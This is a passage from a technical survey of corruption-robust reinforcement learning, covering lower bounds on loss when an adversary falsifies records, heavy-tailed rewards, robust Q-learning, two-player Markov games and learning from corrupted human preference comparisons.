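The adversary can forge at most 1,000 records, and the number of rare records varies around 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 31, so 1,000 forgeries are enough at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues get their figure of 1/4 from the same two-step count they use to prove the dHε lower bound. When p = ε, every rare reward differs and the second step is unnecessary, so the guaranteed probability of failure approaches 1/2 as the dataset grows. If the rare arm makes up 0.9% of the data instead of 1%, the adversary needs only about 900 forgeries, and the algorithm almost always fails.

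### Why a smaller ε does not help

The earlier lower bounds shrink with ε because they hold the size of the problem or the coverage of the data fixed. If the rare arm's share of the data stays at p = 5%, the loss of ε/(2p) falls from 0.1 to 0.01 when ε falls from 1% to 0.1%. In this theorem, the problem changes with ε. However small ε is, there is a bandit whose rare arm makes up a fraction ε of the data, so the adversary can rewrite every record of that arm.

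A learner that knows ε can't determine such an arm's true average reward either, but it knows not to rely on the arm's data. With ε = 1%, the pessimistic learner subtracts 1 from the rare arm's average and about 0.01 from the common arm's, leaving 0 and 0.49, so it picks the common arm. Its guarantee of 2ε/ν(a*) limits its loss in the forged world to about 0.02. If it assumed ε = 0, it would subtract nothing and pick the rare arm. The right choice for the same dataset therefore depends on ε, and not knowing ε raises the possible loss in the forged world from 0.02 to 0.5. With ε = 0.01% and an arm that makes up 0.01% of the data, the possible loss rises from 0.0002 to 0.5.

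The learner's uncertainty about ε can be quite limited. In the setting of Zhang and colleagues, it may know that the adversary corrupted either exactly 1% of the data or none of it, but not which.

The argument also assumes that the learner does not know κ, the relative condition number of the best policy. κ is 1/p = 100 in the clean world and 1/(1−p) ≈ 1.01 in the forged one. The learner can count each arm's records, but it can't compute κ without knowing which arm is best. If it knew that κ was at most some number K, it could ignore every arm with less than a fraction 1/K of the data and pick the arm with the highest average among the rest. A short calculation, not in the paper, shows that it would then lose at most Kε when the adversary changes only rewards, and it would not need to know ε. With K = 2, it would ignore the rare arm and choose correctly in the forged world.

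Finally, the theorem requires an algorithm to succeed on clean data even when the best arm is rare. Without that requirement, the algorithm may choose the common arm, which gives a permanent loss of 0.5 in the clean world, or toss a fair coin, which loses 0.25 on average in both worlds. Every rule loses at least 0.25 on average in one of the two worlds, so dropping the requirement moves the loss or divides it between them but does not remove it.

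### Accurate estimates with unknown accuracy

Estimating ε from the data first does not work, and *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives a simple example of why. If a coin never lands heads but an adversary replaces 10% of its flips with heads, the data look the same as clean data from a coin that lands heads 10% of the time, so no number of flips can show whether ε is 0 or 10%.

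Many estimators nevertheless don't need to know ε. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) shows how to convert any robust estimator that needs a tight bound on ε into one that achieves essentially the same accuracy without it. The usual approach, Lepski's method, runs the estimator at many assumed levels of corruption and draws an error range around each result. Every range whose assumed level is at least the true ε should contain the true value. The method picks the smallest level whose range overlaps the ranges of all higher levels. The resulting estimate's error is at most three times the radius of the range for the true ε.

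However, the level the method picks can be far below the true ε, so the learner does not know how large the error may be. For the rare arm in the example, all the ranges are centred on 1 and overlap, so the method picks the lowest level and estimates a reward of 1. In the forged world this estimate is wrong by 1. An estimator that knows ε could not guarantee a smaller error, but here the learner does not know that the error could be this large. A pessimistic learner needs to know this because it uses the size of the possible error to decide which arms to avoid.

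Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, studied how short a confidence interval for the mean of Gaussian data can be when some of the data may be corrupted. With n samples and a known ε, the shortest valid interval has a length of order 1/√n + ε. If the interval must remain valid for every ε up to 5%, the order becomes 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)). For a million clean samples, these lengths are about 0.001 and 0.27, ignoring constants. Halving the second length would take 10²⁴ samples. The second interval is this long even when the data contain no false records, because it has to allow for them.

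Not knowing how much data is corrupted can still lead to wider confidence intervals when the adversary is limited. In *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model*, Wang, Chai and Gao (2026) let the adversary shift the means of some observations but not change the measurement noise. If the amount of corrupted data and the noise level are both unknown, no valid interval can be shorter than order n^(−1/8), which is about 0.18 for a million samples.

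A linear MDP needs an error allowance in every direction of the feature space. *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the closest statistical result, for confidence sets around the mean of a d-dimensional Gaussian. The best possible width is almost the same as in one dimension, with log(n/d) in place of log n, but reaching it appears to be computationally infeasible. The evidence covers a broad class of algorithms that use the data only through approximate averages. To reach a width of 1/√m, they need either exponentially many averages or a precision that takes about d^m samples, up to a constant in the exponent. Halving the width multiplies m by four, which raises that number of samples to the fourth power. But a fast algorithm can estimate the mean itself with optimal error without knowing ε.

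### What each way out costs

The simplest solution is to assume an upper bound on ε, which Zhang and colleagues' algorithm for partial coverage already requires. In the example, a pessimistic learner with a bound of 1% picks the common arm and loses 0.5 if the data are clean. With a bound of 0.4%, it subtracts 0.4 from the rare arm's average and almost nothing from the common arm's. That leaves 0.6 for the rare arm and about 0.5 for the common one, so it picks the rare arm and loses 0.5 if the records are forged.

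| Learner | Loss in the clean world | Loss in the forged world |
|---|---|---|
| Trusts all records | 0 | 0.5 |
| Pessimistic, assumes ε is at most 1% | 0.5 | 0 |
| Pessimistic, assumes ε is at most 0.4% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Tries both arms equally often in new rounds, 1% of them corrupted | 0 | 0 |

Uniform coverage makes the allowance unnecessary. If every arm has at least a fraction ξ of the data, a learner that picks the highest average loses at most ε/ξ to false rewards, whatever ε is. With ξ = 20% and ε = 1%, the loss is at most 0.05. For linear MDPs, Zhang and colleagues note that their algorithm for uniform coverage needs neither ε nor ξ, as long as its regression method does not need them. Uniform coverage helps only if the rarest arm is much more common than the false records. In the two-armed example ξ equals ε, so the bound guarantees nothing.

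Collecting such data means often taking actions that seem bad. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies environments that change in response to the policy in use, under Huber contamination. It assumes that every state-action pair appears in the data, and suggests ensuring this by mixing some random exploration into each deployed policy, which a hospital could hardly do when treating patients.

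The last row of the table shows why the construction fails when the learner can choose to sample the rare arm. Suppose the learner tries each arm 5,000 times and the adversary corrupts 100 of the 10,000 rounds. Even if all 100 fall on the rare arm, they make up only 2% of its trials. The arm's observed average is at least 0.98 in the clean world and at most 0.02 in the forged one. The offline adversary could corrupt all of the arm's data only because the arm's share of the dataset was fixed at 1%. By raising that share to 50%, the learner limits its final loss to 2ε without knowing ε, though half of its trials go to the worse arm.

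New data help less if they are also heavily corrupted. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) tests a method that learns from a fixed dataset and then continues training online, with corruption rates of 30% offline and 50% online. At ε = 50%, the 2ε limit equals 1, the largest possible loss.

A similar dilemma arises when a learner combines old and new data. *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* (2026) considers old data from an environment that may differ from the present one by an unknown amount. Any algorithm whose regret over K new episodes grows more slowly than √K when the environments match must have regret of order √K or more in some case where they differ. Regret of order √K still shrinks to zero per episode as K grows, so wrongly trusting old data need not cause a permanent loss when the learner can correct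 itself.

One can also restrict where the corruption falls. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) treats regression with *oblivious* contamination, in which false values occur without regard to the features. In the bandit, about ten of the rare arm's 1,000 records would then be false, far too few to make a worthless arm look perfect. Cho and colleagues' results imply that if fewer than half of an arm's own records are false, 1,000 identical rewards of 1 place its true mean within 0.015 of 1, with 95% confidence.

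### Later offline methods

The theorem applies to every algorithm that uses only the dataset, so later methods can avoid it only by changing the assumptions or the guarantee. In their 2023 work on general function classes, Ye and colleagues assume that the learner is given the total corruption ζ. Tran and colleagues use ε to decide how far the critic's value functions may differ from the fitted ones when the data cover only the best policy. Tuning this allowance by testing policies in the real environment removes the need to know ε, but it requires collecting new data.

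Certified defences compute how much poisoning a learned policy can withstand, so they need no value of ε in advance. *COPA* (2022) splits the dataset into parts, trains a policy on each and has the policies vote on every action. If one action leads by enough votes, poisoning a small number of trajectories cannot change the outcome. With 100 parts in the two-armed example, nearly all the policies would vote for the rare arm, and the certificate would cover about 50 changed records, whereas the adversary changed 1,000. The certificate is correct, but it guarantees only that the choice is stable, and the choice may still be wrong.

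*Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead gives a lower bound on the policy's expected return for each amount of poisoning. The owner of the data still has to assume an upper bound on how much poisoning is realistic. The method adds noise to training, which lowers performance when the data is clean. On a simulated cheetah, the average return fell from 96.47 without noise to 83.4 at the highest noise level tested.

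Other recent methods try to repair the data or give suspicious records less weight. *ADG* (2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of generative model, to recover corrupted datasets, and its main experiments fix the corruption rate at 30%. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) treats poisoned trajectories as an unknown mixture and weights the demonstrations a policy learns from. These methods can work well when false records look different from true ones. In the two-armed example, true and false records look the same, so a method without outside information would have to treat 1,000 true records the same way as 1,000 forged ones.

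## Heavy-tailed rewards: a larger floor, and problems where the best policy is still found

Most of the floors so far are for rewards between 0 and 1, and they shrink in proportion to ε. Many real rewards have no such limit. An online shop, for example, earns nothing from most visitors and a large sum from a few. Such rewards can be *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values occur much more often than under a Gaussian. If the only guarantee is that the standard deviation of the rewards is at most σ, the floor rises to order σ√ε, as does the error in estimating an average from corrupted data.

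### How rare rewards raise the floor to √ε

Suppose one advertisement earns 10 from one viewer in a hundred and nothing from the others. Its reward has an average of 0.1 and a standard deviation just under 1. A second advertisement never earns anything. An adversary who controls 1% of the second advertisement's records can write a reward of 10 in each, and the two advertisements then produce the same data. An adversary who can replace records of its choice could instead change the first advertisement's rewards of 10 to 0. Either way, no amount of data lets the learner tell an average of 0.1 from an average of 0.

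A reward of σ/√ε that occurs with probability ε adds σ√ε to the average, and its variance is at most ε × σ²/ε = σ². As ε falls, the adversary can imitate only rarer rewards, but these can be larger, so the amount added falls only in proportion to √ε. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, a reward that occurs 1% of the time adds at most 0.01 to the average.

A learner can keep its error to this order by ignoring every reward larger than a cut-off M. Suppose the mean square of the true rewards is at most σ². Ignoring the true rewards above M changes the average by at most σ²/M, while the false rewards below M change it by at most about εM. These two bounds are equal when M = σ/√ε, and each is then σ√ε. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the best cut-off is 10 and the total error is at most about 0.2. With a cut-off of 100, false rewards alone could shift the average by 1.

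The same reasoning works when the learner knows a bound on a different moment of the rewards, namely that the average of |reward − mean|ᵏ is at most σᵏ. A reward of σ/ε^(1/k) with probability ε satisfies this bound, up to a constant, and moves the average by σε^(1−1/k). Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Policy Recovery in Offline RL*, prove that for 1 < k ≤ 2 no estimator can achieve a smaller order of error, and that a trimmed mean achieves this order.

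| What the learner knows | Order of the error | At ε = 0.01, σ = 1 | Reduction in ε that halves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment k = 1.5 (the variance may be infinite) | σε^(1/3) | 0.22 | 8 times |
| Moment k = 2 (the variance) | σε^(1/2) | 0.1 | 4 times |
| Moment k = 4 | σε^(3/4) | 0.03 | 2.5 times |
| Rewards between 0 and 1 | ε | 0.01 | 2 times |

As k approaches 1, the exponent approaches zero, and even a tiny amount of contamination can cause an error close to σ.

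Bounds that measure corruption by its total size C can hide this effect. The earlier regret bound for heavy-tailed generalized linear bandits has a corruption term proportional to C, which looks like the linear rate for bounded rewards. But if an adversary writes a reward of 10 in 1% of K rounds, then ε = 0.01 and C = 0.1K, so the average loss C/K is 0.1, or √ε. There are still few results for corrupted heavy-tailed rewards. *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026) notes that most work on corrupted linear contextual bandits assumes sub-Gaussian noise.

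### Q-learning with false rewards

Q-learning, one of the oldest and most widely used reinforcement learning methods, keeps a table with one entry for each state-action pair. Each entry estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action and behaving optimally afterwards. After every step, the learner moves the entry for the pair just visited a small part of the way towards a target, which is the reward received plus γ times the highest entry for the next state. If the entry moves 1% of the way each time, a single false reward of 1,000,000 shifts it by about 10,000.

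*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2026) studies the case where each observed reward is false with probability ε. A false reward can be any number, but the states and actions in the data are correct. The true rewards need only have a variance of at most σ².

Their algorithm stores all past rewards for each pair and replaces the latest reward in the update with a trimmed mean. It uses half of the stored rewards to set a lower and an upper cut-off, with a small share of that half lying beyond each. It then moves any reward in the other half that falls outside the cut-offs to the nearer cut-off, and averages that half.

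A trimmed mean can still be badly wrong on rare occasions, especially with few records. The algorithm therefore also sets a threshold, which tightens as data accumulate, and uses zero in place of any trimmed mean whose absolute value exceeds it. It also uses zero for every reward during an initial period, until it has probably visited each pair often enough.

After T steps, the largest error in the table is, with high probability and up to logarithms, at most of order

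s/(λ^(3/2)·(1−γ)^(5/2)·√T) + σ√ε/(λ(1−γ)),

where λ is the share of steps that visit the rarest pair and s is the larger of σ and the limit on the mean rewards. The first term vanishes as data accumulate, and the second remains. The size of the false rewards does not appear in either.

The factor 1/λ can make the bound useless. If the rarest pair takes up 1% of the steps, the second term at ε = 0.01, σ = 1 and γ = 0.9 is 100, ignoring constants, but no true entry exceeds 10 if mean rewards are at most 1.

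This factor looks like the factor d in the offline floor, but here the adversary cannot concentrate its budget on a rare pair. Records are corrupted at random, and the adversary chooses only what the false ones contain. About 1% of each pair's rewards are therefore false, however rare the pair is. The proof counts a pair's reward error at every step, although the pair's table entry changes only when the learner visits that pair. A short calculation, not in the paper, suggests that counting only those visits removes 1/λ from the corruption term.

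The algorithm needs the value of λ and an upper bound on ε, but a variant does not need σ. The variant's threshold includes a power of the number of steps t, such as t⁵, which eventually exceeds any fixed σ. For σ = 1,000, t⁵ exceeds σ at the fourth step. The corruption term is the same for the variant as for the original algorithm.

Maity and Mitra state their theorem for any ε below one half, but the trimming in their algorithm requires a much smaller ε. The algorithm sets aside a share of at least 12ε at each end of the sorted rewards. Once ε reaches 1/24, or about 4%, the lower cut-off is no longer below the upper one.

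### Updating in batches, and false next states

*Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (Maity and Mitra, July 2026) removed the factor 1/λ by changing the algorithm. The new version collects a large batch of data without changing the table, then computes a robust average for every pair and updates the whole table at once. The number of batches needs to grow only with the logarithm of T.

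When only rewards are false, the remaining error is of order σ√ε/(1−γ), which matches the lower bound below. Batching also reduces the error due to limited data, which now grows like 1/√λ instead of 1/λ^(3/2). A pair that takes up 1% of the steps therefore makes this error 10 times larger instead of 1,000 times.

The adversary in this work can also falsify the next state. A false next state affects the update through the highest table entry for that state, and the algorithm keeps all entries within a known range. It can therefore clip these values to the range, as with bounded rewards. The resulting error is proportional to ε, not √ε, but the range is itself proportional to the horizon. The final error is at most of order

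s·ε/(1−γ)² for false next states, and σ√ε/(1−γ) for false rewards.

If both kinds of corruption affect 1% of the steps and s = σ = 1, the two terms are equal at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99, the term for next states is 100 and the term for rewards is 10. With a long horizon, false next states can therefore do more damage, even though their term shrinks faster as ε falls. In the offline section, the loss from false transitions was of order dH²ε. The factor d is missing here because the false records occur at random and so are spread evenly over the pairs.

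If the rewards also lie in a known range, the learner can clip them too. For rewards between 0 and 1, the reward term becomes ε/(1−γ), which has the same form as the online floor. Clipping is better than a trimmed mean only when the range is narrower than about σ/√ε, which is 10 for σ = 1 and ε = 0.01. With those values and rewards between 0 and 1,000, false records can shift the clipped average by about 10, while a trimmed mean keeps the error at order 0.1.

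Maity and Mitra tested the batch algorithm on a simulated grid with 100 states, 40 actions and γ = 0.5. They set corrupted rewards to −1,000,000 and chose corrupted next states at random. Ordinary Q-learning made very large errors, while the new algorithm's table entries came close to the true values. One experiment used ε = 0.2, where the theorem does not apply. But a reward of −1,000,000 is easy to recognize, so the experiments do not measure the loss from the hard-to-detect false rewards that produce the √ε floor.

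### Estimating a value and choosing an action

The lower bound in Maity and Mitra's first paper uses a process with one state and one action. The true reward is nonzero with probability ε/(4(1−ε)), and its nonzero value is σ/√ε in one version of the process and −σ/√ε in the other. With ε = 0.01 and σ = 1, the nonzero reward is 10 or −10 and has a probability of about 0.25%, so the average reward is about 0.025 or −0.025.

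The adversary adds both positive and negative rewards, but more of whichever sign is missing from the true rewards. In both versions, the learner then sees 10 in 0.5% of the records, −10 in another 0.5% and zero in the rest. If γ = 0.99, the true value of the action is about 2.5 in one version and −2.5 in the other, so any estimate is wrong by at least about 2.5 in at least one of them. Maity and Mitra state a floor of order σ√ε/(1−γ) and a failure probability of at least 1/4. Because the data have the same distribution in both versions, the basic two-world argument raises the bound on the failure probability to 1/2.

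With only one action, however, the learner cannot choose a wrong policy, so its suboptimality is zero even though its estimate may be wrong by 2.5. By itself, the theorem limits only how well anyone can estimate values, not how well they can choose a policy. That limit still matters to an owner who wants to know what a policy will earn.

Adding a second action, which the learner knows always gives zero reward, turns this into a limit on policies. This step does not come from a published source. The uncertain action is better than the second action in the first version and worse in the second, by about 0.025 per step. A learner that commits to one action loses about 2.5 in one of the versions, and a learner that divides its choices equally loses about 1.25 in each.

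Maity and Mitra's construction uses only about a quarter of the rare rewards that the adversary could hide. If the uncertain action gives a reward of 10 with probability 1% in one case and −10 with probability 1% in the other, its average reward is 0.1 or −0.1. The adversary can write −10 in nearly all the false records in the first case and 10 in the second, so the data are again identical. The learner that commits now loses 0.1 per step, or 10 in total. In general, the floor for this learner is σ√ε/(1−γ). For the same ε and γ, the floor in the three-state online problem, where rewards are 0 or 1, is 0.5.

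A lower bound for bandits has the same dependence on ε. In *On Private and Robust Bandits*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove that regret over T rounds is at least of order T·ε^(1−1/k) when the rewards have a bounded k-th moment, with k at least 2. With finite variance, the average regret per round is therefore at least of order √ε. Their setting also requires privacy, which adds a separate term to the bound.

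This regret bound also limits the quality of the final policy, because it holds for every T. If a learner could find a much better policy after some rounds, it could use it in every later round, and its average regret would fall below the floor. The number of actions does not multiply the corruption term, since chance again decides which rewards are corrupted. Wu and colleagues match the bound up to a logarithmic factor with an algorithm that ignores rewards above a cut-off and drops actions that look clearly worse.

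Choosing a policy from estimated values can add another factor of the horizon to the error. If every table entry is within e of its true value, the policy that picks the action with the highest entry in each state loses at most 2e/(1−γ). When e is of order σ√ε/(1−γ), this bound is of order σ√ε/(1−γ)², which exceeds the policy floor by a factor of the horizon.

When only the rewards are uncertain, the learner can avoid this factor. Suppose it has enough data to know the transitions, and its estimate of each mean reward is wrong by at most r. Then its estimate of each policy's value is wrong by at most r/(1−γ), so the policy that is best under the estimated rewards is at most 2r/(1−γ) worse than the true best policy. When r is of order σ√ε, this bound matches the policy floor up to a constant.

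All these floors require noise in the true rewards, which makes false rewards hard to detect. Maity and Mitra point out that if a pair always gives the same true reward and ε is below one half, more than half of its records contain exactly that reward. The median of enough records then equals the true reward, so false rewards cause no lasting error.

### When the best action is far enough ahead

Even with noisy rewards, estimation errors do no harm if the best action still has the highest estimated value. Chen and colleagues use this to show when an offline learner can find an optimal policy exactly. In their setting, episodes have H steps and mean rewards lie between 0 and 1, though individual rewards can be far larger. An adversary inspects the data and can replace up to a fraction ε of the rewards and up to a fraction ε of the next states recorded for each state-action pair at each step.

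This limit protects rare pairs. In the offline floor, an adversary allowed to corrupt 1% of all records could falsify 20% of a rare pair's rewards. Doing so here would raise the uncertainty about the pair's mean from order 0.1σ to order 0.45σ.

The learner uses pessimistic value iteration, with a trimmed mean for the rewards and an ordinary average for the values of the next states. It needs data only on the state-action pairs that an optimal policy uses, each of which must appear with at least some fixed frequency. A pair with too few records gets an infinite allowance.

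The *action gap* Δ is the smallest amount of reward, including later reward, that a wrong action loses relative to the best one in any state that an optimal policy visits. Suppose the allowances for reward and next state add up to at most b for every state-action pair that an optimal policy uses. Then, by the earlier argument about pessimism, with high probability the learner never overestimates an action and underestimates an optimal one by at most 2Hb in total. If 2Hb is less than Δ, an optimal action has a higher estimate than any wrong one in these states. The learner therefore picks an optimal action at the first step, reaches only states that an optimal policy also visits, and picks an optimal action at each later step for the same reason.

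With unlimited data, the allowances shrink to their corruption terms, and the condition becomes

2H·(C·σ·ε^(1−1/k) + εH) < Δ,

where C depends only on k. When it holds, the suboptimality is zero with high probability, given enough data. (The abstract gives the transition term as εH, but the theorem has 2εH².)

The constant is very large. For k = 2, the paper's formula gives C = 256. In a one-step problem with σ = 1 and Δ = 0.6, the condition holds if one record in a million is false, because the left side is 0.512, but fails if two in a million are false, because the left side rises to 0.72. Above about four in a million, the condition cannot hold for any one-step problem with σ = 1, because the gap is at most 1.

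The theorem also requires an extreme amount of data. With two actions and a failure probability of 5%, the first of these examples needs about 500 billion records of the best action. The theorem proves that exact recovery is possible, but its constants are much too large to predict when a real learner will succeed.

### A sharper threshold for two actions

We can calculate the threshold under Huber contamination for a one-step problem with two actions. (Again, this calculation is not from a published source.) Let σ = 1 and ε = 0.01.

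First suppose one action pays 10 with probability 1%, the other pays −10 with probability 1%, and both pay zero otherwise. Their average rewards are 0.1 and −0.1, a gap of 0.2. The adversary writes −10 in nearly all the false records of the better action and 10 in nearly all those of the worse one. Both actions then have 10 in 0.99% of their records and −10 in another 0.99%. The learner cannot tell which action is better, and if it commits to the wrong one, it loses 0.2 on average.

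Now suppose the gap is 0.3. For each action, the learner can consider every reward distribution with a standard deviation of at most 1 that could have produced the observed data. Any two of these distributions have a total variation distance of at most ε/(1−ε), so their means differ by at most 2σ√(ε/(1−2ε)), or 0.202. The midpoint of the possible means is therefore within 0.101 of the true mean. Given enough data, the action with the higher midpoint is always the better one, because the errors in the two midpoints total at most 0.202, which is less than the gap.

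The threshold is therefore about 2σ√ε. A gap of 0.6 equals this threshold at a contamination level of about 8%, far above the one or two records in a million in Chen and colleagues' condition. Their adversary is stronger than Huber's, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

Lighter tails lower the threshold. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) studies bandits whose true rewards are Gaussian with variance 1, under Huber contamination with a known ε. At ε = 0.01, a gap in mean reward below about 0.025 rules out low regret for any algorithm that must also do well on similar problems. This threshold is the largest gap at which the adversary can make one Gaussian look like the other, and it occurs where their total variation distance is exactly ε/(1−ε). Above it, the regret of the paper's median-based algorithm grows logarithmically with the number of rounds and matches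 the lower bound exactly in the long run for any ε below one half. *Bandits Corrupted by Nature* (Basu and Maillard, 2022) gives an algorithm with near-optimal regret for heavy-tailed rewards.

### Why the floors still hold

The √ε floor describes the hardest problem for a given ε, whose gap is just small enough for the adversary to hide. In exact recovery, the problem is fixed, and the question is how small ε must be for the learner to find the best policy.

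For the pair of actions with a gap of 0.2, the adversary can hide the whole gap at ε = 1%, so the learner may lose 0.2. At ε = 0.25%, the adversary can hide a gap of only about 0.1, so a good learner finds the better action and loses nothing. But the learner can still lose 0.1 on another problem, with σ = 1 and a gap of 0.1. Reducing ε to a quarter of its value therefore halves the worst loss over all problems, consistent with the √ε rate.

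For a fixed gap Δ, recovery is possible up to a contamination level of about Δ²/(4σ²). Making the gap ten times smaller makes this level a hundred times smaller. With a gap of 0.02 and σ = 1, the level is only about one false record in 10,000.

A large problem is likely to contain at least one state in which two actions are almost equally good, and the condition of Chen and colleagues then fails. If a state is rare, the best and second-best policies can differ in value by even less than the action gap in that state. For example, choosing an action that is worse by 0.5 in a state that occurs in 1% of episodes lowers the policy's value by only 0.005. Chen and colleagues compare the error with the action gap of 0.5, so their condition is much easier to meet than one that compares the error with 0.005.

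When the condition fails, the learner may still lose little. If it confuses two nearly equal actions, it loses only the difference between them, and the general bound of 2Hb on the loss still holds. Chen and colleagues leave open which condition is both necessary and sufficient for finding an optimal policy in problems with many steps.

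## Games, human preferences and demonstrations: what changes when rewards are not the data or the goal

In the problems so far, the data include rewards and the learner tries to maximize them. A player with an opponent also needs a strategy that the opponent cannot exploit. Developers of language models often have no recorded rewards, only people's judgements about which of two answers is better. A robot that learns by copying an expert has only a record of what the expert did.

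### Two-player games

In a *two-player zero-sum Markov game*, both players choose an action at every step, and whatever one gains the other loses. The max player tries to maximize the total reward, and the min player tries to minimize it. Their strategies form a *Nash equilibrium* if neither player can do better by changing only their own strategy.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) measures the loss of a learned pair of strategies by its *equilibrium gap*. This is the highest average payoff the max player could get against the learned min strategy, minus the lowest the min player could force on the learned max strategy. If both players in rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1 always choose rock, they draw every round, so the average payoff is 0, as it is in equilibrium. But either player could win every round by switching to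 paper, so the max player's payoff could be as high as 1 or as low as −1, and the gap is 1 − (−1) = 2.

In a two-player game, each tuple in the dataset contains both players' actions, and the adversary inspects the dataset and replaces up to a fraction ε of the tuples. Nika and colleagues prove that every algorithm has a gap of order dHε on some game, with probability at least 1/4. The formula is the same as for a single agent, but in the tabular case d is the number of states times the number of action pairs. With one state and ten actions per player, d = 100.

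The construction again hides a reward on the rarest entry of the table. Nika and colleagues use a tree of states, but one state is enough to show the idea. Suppose each player has five actions, all 25 action pairs are equally common in the data, H is 100 and ε is 1%. The max player should always choose its first action, because the others earn nothing. The reward then depends on the min player's reply, with the second reply giving 0.25 on average and the last three giving 0.375. The first reply gives an average of 0.125 in one version of the game. In the other version, it gives an extra 1 a quarter of the time, which raises its average to 0.375.

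The extra rewards appear in a quarter of 4% of the records, or 1%, so the adversary can erase them. The min player should choose the first reply in one version and the second in the other, but the data look the same in both. If it commits to the wrong reply, the gap is 0.125 per step and 12.5 per episode, or dHε/2 in general.

### How close algorithms for games come

Data on the equilibrium strategies alone do not show what a player would gain by deviating. The dataset must therefore also cover every case in which one player deviates while the other follows the equilibrium. If each player has ten actions and the equilibrium is a single action pair, the dataset must cover 19 of the 100 pairs, including the equilibrium itself.

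Nika and colleagues adapt robust value iteration by keeping two estimates of every value, one that leans low and one that leans high. At each step, the algorithm solves the small game that each estimate defines. It takes the max player's strategy from the low estimate and the min player's from the high one, so each player is pessimistic about its own prospects. Their theorems give the following gaps with unlimited data, when the coverage constants are of order 1/d:

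| Coverage | What the adversary may falsify | Gap due to corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Any part of a tuple | H²dε |
| Equilibrium and one-player deviations, in the corrupted data | Rewards and next states | H²dε |
| Equilibrium and one-player deviations, in the clean data only | Any part of a tuple | H²d^(3/2)√ε |
| As above, and no feature vector is very short | Any part of a tuple | H²d³ε |

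Under uniform coverage, the upper bound exceeds the lower bound by a factor of H. False transitions account for this factor. In the earlier two-state example, they reduce a single agent's performance by order H²dε, and the same loss applies to games because a single-agent problem is a game whose second player has only one action. H²dε is therefore the correct rate when ε is small and coverage is as even as possible.

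The linear rates without uniform coverage are doubtful. Nika and colleagues call their contamination Huber's, but by their definition the adversary chooses which records to falsify. The following one-step game, which does not come from a published source, shows why this matters. The entries are rewards to the max player, and θ is either 0 or 1:

| | Min player: b₁ | Min player: b₂ |
|---|---|---|
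| Max player: a₁ | 0.05 | 1 |
| Max player: a₂ | 0.1·θ | 1 |
| Max player: a₃ | 0 | θ |

The equilibrium is (a₁, b₁) if θ = 0 and (a₂, b₁) if θ = 1. Suppose the pair (a₃, b₂) makes up 1% of the data and no other record depends on θ. This pair is reached only if both players leave the equilibrium, so the coverage condition does not require the data to include it. The condition compares average squared features, and by that measure the data cover (a₂, b₁) as well as they covered the risky action in the earlier single-agent example.

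An adversary with ε = 1% can rewrite every record of (a₃, b₂), so a max player that commits to one action leaves a gap of at least 0.05, or √ε/2, in one of the two cases. This rules out any guarantee of order ε, as in the single-agent example. Adding a feature with the same value for every action pair makes all the feature vectors long, so the result in the last row of the first table cannot hold against this adversary either.

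Both linear rates rely on a regression method developed for Huber contamination, where the false records are chosen at random. Under that model, about 1% of the records of (a₃, b₂) would be false, and the learner could easily determine θ.

### Human preferences

Preference data consist of pairs of trajectories, each pair labeled with the one a person preferred. In the standard *Bradley–Terry model*, a trajectory whose total reward is higher by x wins the comparison with probability 1/(1+e^(−x)). This is 50% for x = 0, 73% for x = 1 and 99.3% for x = 5. The learner never sees a reward, but its loss is still the true reward of a target policy minus that of the learned one.

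*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) lets an adversary inspect N comparisons and alter up to εN of them by flipping the label, rewriting either trajectory, or both. The learner first looks for the reward function that best explains a 1−ε share of the comparisons. To do this, it alternates between choosing the comparisons that best fit the current function and refitting the function to them. It then runs a robust offline algorithm on the trajectories with the learned rewards.

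The loss depends on which of three coverage conditions the data meet. The rates below omit constants, logarithms and factors that depend on the range of the rewards:

| Coverage | Loss due to corruption | Power of ε at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, with constant ξ | (H³ + √(Hd))·ε/ξ | 0.01 |
| Target policy, with relative condition number α | H²d√(αε) + H^(5/4)·d^(3/4)·(αε)^(1/4) | 0.32 |
| Target policy, with generalized coverage ratio ν as well | νH²d^(3/2)·√ε | 0.1 |

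Uniform coverage here applies to both trajectories and the differences between them, because labels depend only on differences in reward. If two behaviours appear equally often in every trajectory, no comparison can show which is worth more.

When the data cover only the target policy, many reward functions fit the comparisons about equally well. The learner searches among them for the one that is least favourable relative to a reference policy. This search requires the slope of the best achievable value as the reward function changes, but robust value iteration returns only the value, with an error of order √ε. The learner can estimate the slope from the values for two reward functions. If the two functions are too close together, the error outweighs the difference in value, and if they are too far apart, the slope can change between them. The best spacing gives a slope error of order ε^(1/4).

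Mandal and colleagues improve this to √ε with a new subroutine that also returns the average features its policy encounters, which give the slope directly. The subroutine requires a bound on the *generalized coverage ratio*, which in the tabular case is roughly the sum of squared ratios between the target policy's visit frequencies and the data's. The number of calls to the subroutine also falls from order 1/ε³ to order 1/ε, or from a million to a hundred at 1% corruption, ignoring other factors.

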